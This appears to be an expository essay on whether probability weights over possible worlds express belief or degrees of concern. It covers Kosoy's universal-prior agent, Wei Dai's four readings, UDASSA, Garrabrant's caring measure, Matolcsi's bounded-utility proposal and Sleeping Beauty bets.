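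A reader objected that people accept a factor of 2^K in prediction because it can cause at most about K errors, but here the factor applies to utilities, which an agent can't get evidence for or against in the same way. The reader suggested that an encoding could make the agent care only about universes with some silly property.

Kosoy replied that an encoding can't create or destroy information, and compared three examples. The first uses 1 for a cell that is on and 0 for a cell that is off, and the second reverses them. In the third, whether a cell is on depends on whether the number of 1s up to that point is odd. The three encodings represent the same history with very different sequences. But if the agent is part of that history, its actions have much the same effect on the number of gliders under all three.

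The reader then described an encoding that would control the agent's behaviour. Suppose the agent values gliders, sees a red light and must decide whether to press a button. In some of the histories consistent with everything it has seen, pressing the button creates gliders, and in others it destroys them. An encoding can assign simpler sequences to the histories in which pressing creates gliders. Those histories then get more weight, and the agent will press. Seeing the red light doesn't change the relative weights, because the light appears in all these histories. In the reader's general version, a short rule assigns a silly action to every possible observation, and the encoding that makes the agent follow the rule is not much longer than the rule itself.

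Kosoy agreed that the prior over histories depends on the encoding, but said it depends just as much on the reference machine. An encoding that forces the agent to take a silly action must be about as complex as a reference machine that does the same. This is true but not very reassuring, because a dogmatic prior can also force an agent to follow a foolish policy with a short description.

The reader is right about histories that the agent can't tell apart. If later observations rule out every history in which pressing helps, the encoding no longer makes the agent press, and Kosoy's comparison with prediction holds. Until then, the factor of 2^K is part of how the agent weighs gliders in one possible history against gliders in another, and predicting well doesn't reduce it. Kosoy's agent also follows updateless decision theory, which chooses a complete plan for responding to observations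 and judges it by the original prior, without updating the weights. The agent's response to an observation still matters only in histories where it makes that observation.

The prior also changes how much Kosoy's agent cares about the future. A program can run another program and discard the first t bits of its output, so an event that comes late in one sequence comes at the start of another. Discarding them takes about K(t) extra bits, and K(t) is at most 2 log₂ t plus a constant. If the discount factor β is 1/2, an event at time 1,000 counts for 2^-1,000 as much as one at the start. But the sequence that starts at time 1,000 of the original has at least about 2^-20 of the original's weight in the prior, up to a constant factor. The agent therefore cares far more about the distant future than its utility function alone would imply, and among distant times it cares most about those that are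 easy to specify, such as 10^100.

Kosoy thought the agent needed some penalty for distant places because otherwise it would care mostly about Boltzmann brains, minds that form by chance in random matter. A reader accepted that some penalty is necessary but asked why it should be this one, and saw no reason to care more about times that are easy to specify than about others equally far away. The reader also pointed out that a machine printing only the later part of a history still has to compute the earlier part. If events inside that hidden computation also counted, the later part would have much less of an advantage.

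Kosoy suggested that only the product of prior and utility matters, in answer to the question of which reference machine to use. Her suggestion doesn't fully solve the problem of extra weight for places that are easy to define. She noted that an agent still can't get rid of that weight if utilities have to be computable.

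## Whether a prior expresses belief or concern, 2009–2026

Kosoy credited Coscott, the mathematician Scott Garrabrant, with the view that only the product of utility and prior matters. Garrabrant thinks the weights in a prior over possible worlds express how much an agent cares about each world. Others think the weights describe the worlds themselves, and some want to settle the rules of belief before asking what anyone cares about. An agent's choices can fit more than one of these views, because how much she cares about a world can be represented in either her prior or her utility function without changing what she does.

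### Dai's four readings

Wei Dai (2009), in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, treats probabilities as weights on complete histories of possible worlds, and considers four things the weights might mean:

- Only one possible world is real, and the weights are beliefs about which one it is.
- All possible worlds are real, and the weights are beliefs about which one we are in.
- Some worlds are more real than others, and the weights measure how real each one is. People who hold this view often speak of "reality fluid".
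- All possible worlds are real, and the weights measure how much we care about each one.

Dai finds something arbitrary in all four. A prior should represent total ignorance, but anyone who examined a universal prior could work out which machine it came from. Nobody could have had that information before observing anything. Evolution may have built useful information into our genes, but we can trust it only if evolution works roughly like Bayesian updating, in which case evolution would need its own prior.

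He leans towards the fourth reading, the caring measure, because people are allowed to have arbitrary values. This reading also fits updateless decision theory, which judges a complete plan by the original weights. He admits that it adds another hard problem about values.

Nesov reached a similar view through his two-measure form, in which neither measure is more objective than the other. He says that once an agent's preferences are given, she isn't free to use probabilities that conflict with them. But he limits this claim to agents whose way of deciding is already fixed. For someone who knows only a world and has a vague idea of how to act in it, probability would be much more separate from preference.

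### Weights that belong to the worlds

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described all computable universes as the outputs of one machine that runs every program, with simpler universes more probable. The physicist Max Tegmark holds that every mathematical structure exists. *PSA* (2026), a short essay on the alternatives, lists both as defenders of an objective measure, although Garrabrant noted that Tegmark's multiverse does not come with a prior by definition.

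Dai started a more detailed theory, UDASSA (for "universal distribution" and "absolute self-selection assumption"), on his mailing list in the late 1990s and later rejected it. It gives weight to observer-moments, stretches of experience so short that the observer notices no change. Its defenders usually assume that the shortest program for an observer-moment has one part that generates a world and another that finds the observer in it. If finding you takes 200 bits and finding a stranger in the same world takes 210, your present moment has 1,024 times the weight of the stranger's.

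David Matolcsi explains that weighting whole universes would not be enough, because the weighted number of planets could still be infinite. If for every n there is a universe with an n-bit description and 2^n planets, each one adds 2^-n × 2^n = 1 to the sum, which therefore diverges as in the St Petersburg game. UDASSA avoids this by dividing each universe's weight among its moments, so their total weight can't exceed 1. Yudkowsky suggested much the same thing when discussing the leverage penalty.

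This also answers Pascal's mugger. If the moments in which people like you eat an ice cream have a combined weight of one in a trillion, then anything the mugger could do for everyone else matters at most about a trillion times as much as making those moments as good as possible, so he can't offer you 3↑↑↑3 times as much.

### Garrabrant's dialogue

In 2014 Garrabrant set out the caring view in a dialogue. One speaker, A, describes creatures that have evolved in a simulation of the Game of Life and may be about to destroy themselves. The other, B, hopes they survive. A then says the simulation has been stopped. B still hopes they survive, because he cares about what the rules would produce if someone ran them for long enough. When A adds that the rules take millions of bits to describe, B still hopes, "but not nearly as much".

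B weights utility by simplicity because he thinks simple worlds matter more. He doesn't think some worlds exist more than others. For Garrabrant, "Paris exists" means only that Paris is in the visible universe. B points out that he makes exactly the same decisions as someone who thinks simple worlds are more likely to exist.

A supporter of this view used the digits of pi to argue that you can care about something that doesn't exist. You would pay a penny now to save your family in case some remote digit is even, and another penny in case it is odd, although one of these cases is impossible. This is weak support, because someone who uses probabilities only for beliefs would also pay both pennies if she didn't know the digit.

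### Belief before utility

The physicist Edwin Jaynes instead wanted rules for reasoning that don't mention bets or desires. In *Probability Theory*, published in 2003 after his death, he assumed that we can write degrees of plausibility as real numbers, that these degrees should agree with common sense, and that two ways of working out the plausibility of a claim should give the same result.

Suppose we want to know how plausible it is that a train is late, a passenger misses her connection and she spends the night at the station. We can combine the first two events and then add the third, or combine the last two and then add the first. In 1946 the physicist Richard Cox argued that if both orders must always give the same answer, we can rescale plausibilities so that P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A). A similar argument about negation gives P(A) + P(not A) = 1. Neither argument uses utilities,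 which are needed only when someone has to choose an action.

This gives the prior a meaning of its own, so we no longer have to infer Mr. Smith's beliefs from his bets. But the rules don't determine which prior to use. If we multiply a universal prior by a concern factor and rescale the result to sum to 1, the new weights obey the same laws of probability as the normalised old ones. Jaynes wanted to close this gap by requiring people with the same information to assign the same probabilities, and by treating possibilities alike when nothing distinguishes them. That works for the six faces of a die, but it can't work for an infinite list of worlds, because equal positive weights would sum to infinity and zero weights would sum to zero.

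Someone who follows Jaynes therefore still needs an argument for one prior over worlds. But she could say that the prior is a belief that nobody has fully justified, without concluding that it expresses concern.

### Wishful thinking and anticipation

A reader of Dai's essay asked why anyone who holds the caring view should prefer the simplicity prior to a "wishful thinking" prior, which favours worlds where everything turns out well. If no fact settles which world is real, believing in the pleasant ones seems to have no downside.

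Dai replied that this isn't the prior the reader has. He argued that people also care about worlds where things go badly and want to make those better, and that they have no more reason to swap their prior than to swap their utility function for one that rates every outcome as perfect. He asked whether the reader, after hearing a conclusive argument that all possible worlds are real, would spend all his money on lottery tickets. If not, Dai argued, the reader already cares more about simple worlds.

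Another objector asked Garrabrant why he didn't walk into a casino and care really hard about winning. The answer in that thread was that this confuses wanting to win with caring more about the worlds where one wins. Suppose a woman already holds a lottery ticket. If she would love to win, we add the same large amount to her utility in every world where she does. This has no effect on whether she puts down a deposit on a yacht today, because the deposit doesn't change the draw. If she instead cares a million times as much about worlds where she wins, the benefit of having a yacht in those worlds also counts a million times as much, so she will pay the deposit. She could describe herself as sure of winning, but she would know that in nearly all worlds she loses both the draw and the deposit.

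Dai's reader still thought there was a question about what he himself would experience. His wishes as a young man hadn't come true, and he took this as evidence that he would continue to experience a world with simple laws. But he would have the same memories in a world that obeys simple laws until tonight and then puts $1,000 in his bank account. He can't use those memories to rule that world out unless he already gives it less weight.

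Matolcsi (2026), in *Probabilities are not the right concept*, tries to explain anticipation as a kind of bet. Anticipating an event means spending time thinking about its consequences, which is wasted if the event doesn't happen. Being surprised means ending up in a situation you hadn't planned for. This account covers everything anticipation does for a decision. It won't satisfy people who think there is a further fact about what they will see next, but they would have to explain how that fact could affect what they do.

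The 2022 post *what does probability really mean* asked whether the community in which Dai and Garrabrant write had reached a consensus. The writer had the impression that many people preferred the caring view, but had reservations about that view.

### Why the world looks simple

In Garrabrant's dialogue, A asks why we find ourselves in a simple world if simple worlds don't exist more than others, since that seems extremely unlikely. B asks which measure makes it unlikely. A assumes a measure of existence in asking the question.

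Benya (2014), in *I like simplicity, but not THAT much*, considers what follows if every possible experience occurs. Many complicated worlds look simple to the people in them, so someone who sees orderly surroundings can't conclude that her world is simple, but she can still act as if it is, provided she cares more about what happens in simple worlds. A reader replied that most complicated worlds don't look simple at all, so the order we see should still astonish us. B's answer applies here too, since "most" has no meaning for infinitely many worlds without a measure or a set sequence for counting them. But that answer only removes the puzzle. Garrabrant can't say that we should expect to see order, as a defender of an objective simplicity measure can.

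Benya mainly doubts that concern for a world should fall so steeply with the length of its description. Suppose a voice from nowhere makes the same announcement to everyone on Earth, and nothing else ever breaks the laws of physics. If the exception takes 100 bits to describe, weighting by program length reduces this world's weight by a factor of 2^100. Benya would still consider it a fairly simple world and care about its people almost as much as without the exception.

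The contributor kokotajlod objected that the caring view lets anyone defend a strange belief by adjusting their values to fit it. Suppose someone believes that a teapot orbits the Sun between Mars and Jupiter. In a large enough universe, many copies of her live near such a teapot. She can say that those copies matter most to her, and then no observation could show that she is acting unreasonably.

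Garrabrant accepted that there is no objective difference between her case and his. He compared this to his view that killing is wrong, which he holds firmly without thinking that an objective principle supports it. His position is consistent, but the fit between his theory and ordinary behaviour isn't evidence for the theory, because he chose the weights that produce the fit.

### Minds shaped by one environment

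One of Garrabrant's critics asked which of our ancestors (monkeys, fish or bacteria) first cared about all possible worlds according to their simplicity. Bacteria have adapted to their own surroundings rather than to a mixture of all possible ones. If evolution works like learning, it should produce minds that start from the information already gained, because returning to the original prior would discard it.

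Garrabrant replied that his decisions don't depend on his concern for worlds he can't affect. Caring about all worlds, weighted by simplicity, leads to the same actions as caring only about the worlds that contain him. Natural selection would therefore not remove the wider concern, though this doesn't explain how the concern arose.

Commenting on Benya's post, Nesov thought evolution had probably removed minds that expected strange events, leaving minds that expect regular ones. He noted that he relied on his own preference for simplicity in choosing this explanation over one in which magic produced the same minds. In the same discussion, Dai suggested that the way people distribute their care can't differ too much from a universal prior, because a brain holds a finite amount of information.

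Dominance supports Dai's suggestion only weakly. If a person's distribution of care takes a billion bits to specify, the constant is only about 2^-1,000,000,000, so an agent with the universal prior could still disagree with her about almost every decision. Dominance also allows her to ignore worlds to which the universal prior gives a lot of weight. Dai warned against concluding that we should care more about simple worlds, and thought the universal prior might be a distraction.

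### People in complicated worlds

Several readers objected that it is wrong to care less about people because their physics is ugly. One agreed that we prefer elegant laws and that we care about other people, but saw no reason why preferring elegant laws should make us care less about people. Under Garrabrant's weights, suffering counts about a millionth as much in a world that takes 20 more bits to describe than ours.

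Dai suggested a way to care about everyone equally and still end up with these weights. Every infinite string of bits is treated as an input to a universal machine, and care is divided evenly between strings that start with 0 and strings that start with 1, then evenly again at each later bit. Of the 1,024 possible values of the first ten bits, 128 begin with a given 3-bit program and 16 begin with a given 6-bit program. The simpler world gets eight times as much care in total because eight times as many inputs produce it, while each input counts the same. Garrabrant justified his own weights the same way, although he wouldn't say that there are "more copies" of simple worlds, since he recognises no measure except the one he assigns.

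This makes the view sound fairer than it is. What counts as equal treatment depends on the machine. Sterkenburg proved that other sources of random bits lead to the same set of universal priors, so even the fair coin isn't neutral. Someone in a complicated world could reasonably complain that we chose the machine on which she counts for less.

### Bigfoot, obelisks and copied worlds

The choice of machine is just as hard for the objective view. Matolcsi imagines a friend who thinks there is a 50% chance that Bigfoot is in the next room. On some universal machine, "the laws of physics, plus Bigfoot next door" is a very short program. The choice of machine would stop mattering with unlimited evidence, but Matolcsi has to decide now whether to open the door.

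In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith looked for a reason to favour short programs on any machine, and found only a weak one. At most 1,000 programs can each have a probability of 1/1,000 or more, and a similar limit holds for any other threshold, so every prior must eventually give long programs very little weight. But a prior can favour longer programs up to any chosen length before the probabilities start to fall, and shuffling all its probabilities at random would not remove the eventual fall.

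Carlsmith was more sceptical of UDASSA. If several people in one world have exactly your experiences, UDASSA implies that you are more likely to be whichever of them is easiest to locate. If the weights express concern instead, it implies that you should care more about that person. Carlsmith found both versions unappealing. He also doubted that anyone knows what the theory implies. The shortest program for an experience might not divide into a world and a location, because the same bits could help specify both. In that case, we can't compare two people in a world by how many bits it takes to specify their locations.

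One of UDASSA's apparent successes turned out to depend on such details. If random matter goes on forever, it may produce infinitely many Boltzmann brains and far fewer ordinary ones. Matolcsi argued that UDASSA gives the random brains almost no weight, because specifying when and where one forms takes so many bits. A reader pointed out that one could instead locate an ordinary brain and then ask for its first copy in the random matter, which takes only a fixed number of extra bits. Matolcsi agreed, and guessed that the copy might have about 2^-20 of the original's weight. The reader added that on some machines the instruction to look in random matter would take no extra bits, and then no amount of observation would remove the preference for Boltzmann brains.

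People could also change their own weight in the prior. Suppose it takes 200 bits to locate our civilisation by its coordinates, but only 60 to specify the one with the biggest golden obelisk. By building that obelisk, we would multiply our weight by 2^140. Other civilisations would have the same incentive, so all of them might put their resources into obelisks. Matolcsi got this example from others and considers it a joke version of a real problem, since civilisations could race to perform some enormous but easily described computation for the same purpose.

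In a stranger example of his, people write a program for a world with endless time and resources, and include copies of their own minds. The program is so long that its world has almost no weight. They then cover the galaxy with printed copies of it. A short program can now generate our universe, find its most common text and run that text as a program, so the better world gains enormous weight. If weight measures how real a world is, printing the copies has made that world more real, even though nobody ran the program.

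Schmidhuber later proposed a speed prior, which also penalises programs that take a long time to run. Matolcsi doubts that it would help, because on his understanding the penalty grows only with the logarithm of the running time.

The same examples are a problem for anyone who weights their concern for worlds strictly by program length. But a person whose weights express concern can decline to count obelisks and printed copies, as Matolcsi does. He adds that reality fluid would be undetectable, since he wouldn't notice anything if he walked to the other side of the room and there was very little of it there. This seems a good reason to drop the idea. However, Garrabrant's weights matched ordinary induction because they followed program length, so someone who departs from program length whenever the result looks silly can't rely on that match.

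### Caring about more than simplicity

Matolcsi shares Garrabrant's view that the weights are a matter of value, but he doesn't value mathematical simplicity enough to base all the weights on it. He could just as well give half his concern to the most dramatic universe, a quarter to the next most dramatic, and so on. His own proposal spreads concern over many distributions of worlds and limits how much utility each can contribute. A distribution with 2% of his concern can never contribute more than 2% of his total utility, even if he discovers that it contains a trillion times as many people as he thought.

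He gives mathematically simple worlds only about 0.1% of his concern, yet concludes that he should act mostly for their sake. The other 99.9% goes to worlds ordered by qualities such as drama or beauty. He sees no dragons, so he reasons that he can influence those worlds, if at all, only by some odd route that passes through a place with simple physics. He gives such a route a weight of 0.1%, for the same reason that simplicity gets 0.1% of his concern, then divides by four because the story is unnatural. That leaves about 0.025%, against 0.1% for the simple worlds, so simple worlds account for about 80% of his influence. He raises this to 99% after further adjustments, partly because he has no idea what would help the other worlds. He admits that the numbers are made up.

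Without limits on utility, one distribution with a tiny weight and an infinite reward would determine every decision, and Matolcsi would again face the problem of Pascal's mugging.

### Adding up the worlds without weights

*PSA* proposes doing without a measure. It is inspired by Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who uses hyperreal numbers to compare infinite totals. We would consider every computation that contains our present observations, count how many continue in each possible way, and divide by the total. To judge an action, we would add up everything we care about across all these computations.

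The answer depends on the order in which we add. Suppose infinitely many computations continue with a red light and infinitely many with a green one. If we list them alternately, about half of any long initial stretch is red. If we list two red ones for every green one, the share is about two thirds, although the list contains the same computations. We can get any share from 0 to 1 by choosing the order.

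The essay acknowledges this and suggests that the only principled order might come from a universal machine, which could bring back some form of the simplicity prior. That would also bring back the choice of machine and the weight given to whatever is easy to find. Marginal Revolution's *On infinite ethics* (2026) notes a similar gap in Ord's method, since some hyperreal values depend on the choice of an ultrafilter and nothing settles which one to use. It is hard to see how the proposal avoids a measure if the order determines every probability.

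The essay also suggests that simple worlds might recur more often among all computations and so contribute more to the sum. A reader of Garrabrant's dialogue made a similar argument in 2014, saying that worlds that look simple should be very numerous because we can add countless unnoticeable exceptions to simple laws, such as an extra photon at one place and time. A critic replied that we can just as easily add a giant black hole at the same place. Matching one world to many variants also proves nothing in an infinite collection, since we can pair every even number with ten odd ones without making a whole number more likely to be odd.

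Another critic objected that counting can't replace probability even for a biased coin, whose two outcomes have unequal chances. The reply was that we should use quantum probabilities within a universe and sum only across universes. The critic found this less satisfying than the universal prior, which handles both levels at once. The essay's author then explained that the sum is over computations, not universes, and agreed that the proposal depends on whether this sum recovers a simplicity prior, which the critic suspected it can't. The proposal also doesn't yet explain why we aren't Boltzmann brains.

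### What choices could show

Suppose one person believes that World 1 is eight times as real as World 2 and cares equally about everyone in both. Another thinks the worlds are equally real and cares eight times as much about World 1. The difference in their priors is exactly offset by the difference in their utilities. Whenever this happens, both people make the same bets, so their bets can't show which of them is right.

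Disagreements about the size of the weights do affect behaviour, such as whether someone opens the door when a friend warns of Bigfoot, or whether a civilisation builds obelisks. A person who held both views might also behave differently. If a world with a 20-bit advantage were a million times as real and she also cared a million times as much about it, she would give it a trillion times as much weight. Garrabrant said he wouldn't count simplicity twice. He argued that there is only one weight, and that if someone proved an objective measure exists, it would replace his own.

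A reader asked Dai how anyone would behave differently after learning that one of the four readings was correct. Dai answered that the readings make different arguments relevant. Someone who thinks a prior describes reality will look for evidence or a theory of what exists, while someone who thinks it expresses concern will turn to moral philosophy. They could make identical choices at first and then choose differently as they hear new arguments.

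Bets can also fail to separate belief from value when the same person has several copies of an experience. Matolcsi uses the case of Sleeping Beauty. Researchers put her to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and make her forget each waking. Whenever she wakes, she chooses between two bets. One gives her a piece of chocolate if the coin landed heads, and the other gives her a piece if a random device succeeds, which it does with probability p each time. We take the p that makes her indifferent between the bets as her probability of heads.

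If two pieces she forgets are worth twice as much as one, the device is worth 1/2 × p + 1/2 × 2p = 1.5p. Choosing heads is worth 1/2, so she is indifferent at p = 1/3. If repeating an experience she has forgotten adds nothing, the device is worth 1/2 × p + 1/2 × (1 − (1 − p)²), and she is indifferent at about 0.382. So her probability of heads, measured this way, depends on how she values repeated experiences. Matolcsi still finds probabilities useful for questions about rain or inflation, but for questions about copies and simulations he asks only which action to take.

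Kokotajlod described a disagreement that would affect people's choices but that those choices would never settle. In the example, people split into two camps over which simplicity prior to use, and the two priors give different predictions for a huge experiment. The camps would bet against each other before the experiment. If the priors express belief, the result is evidence about which camp had the better theory. If they express concern, the losers can say that they made no prediction and just happen to live in one of the worlds they cared less about.
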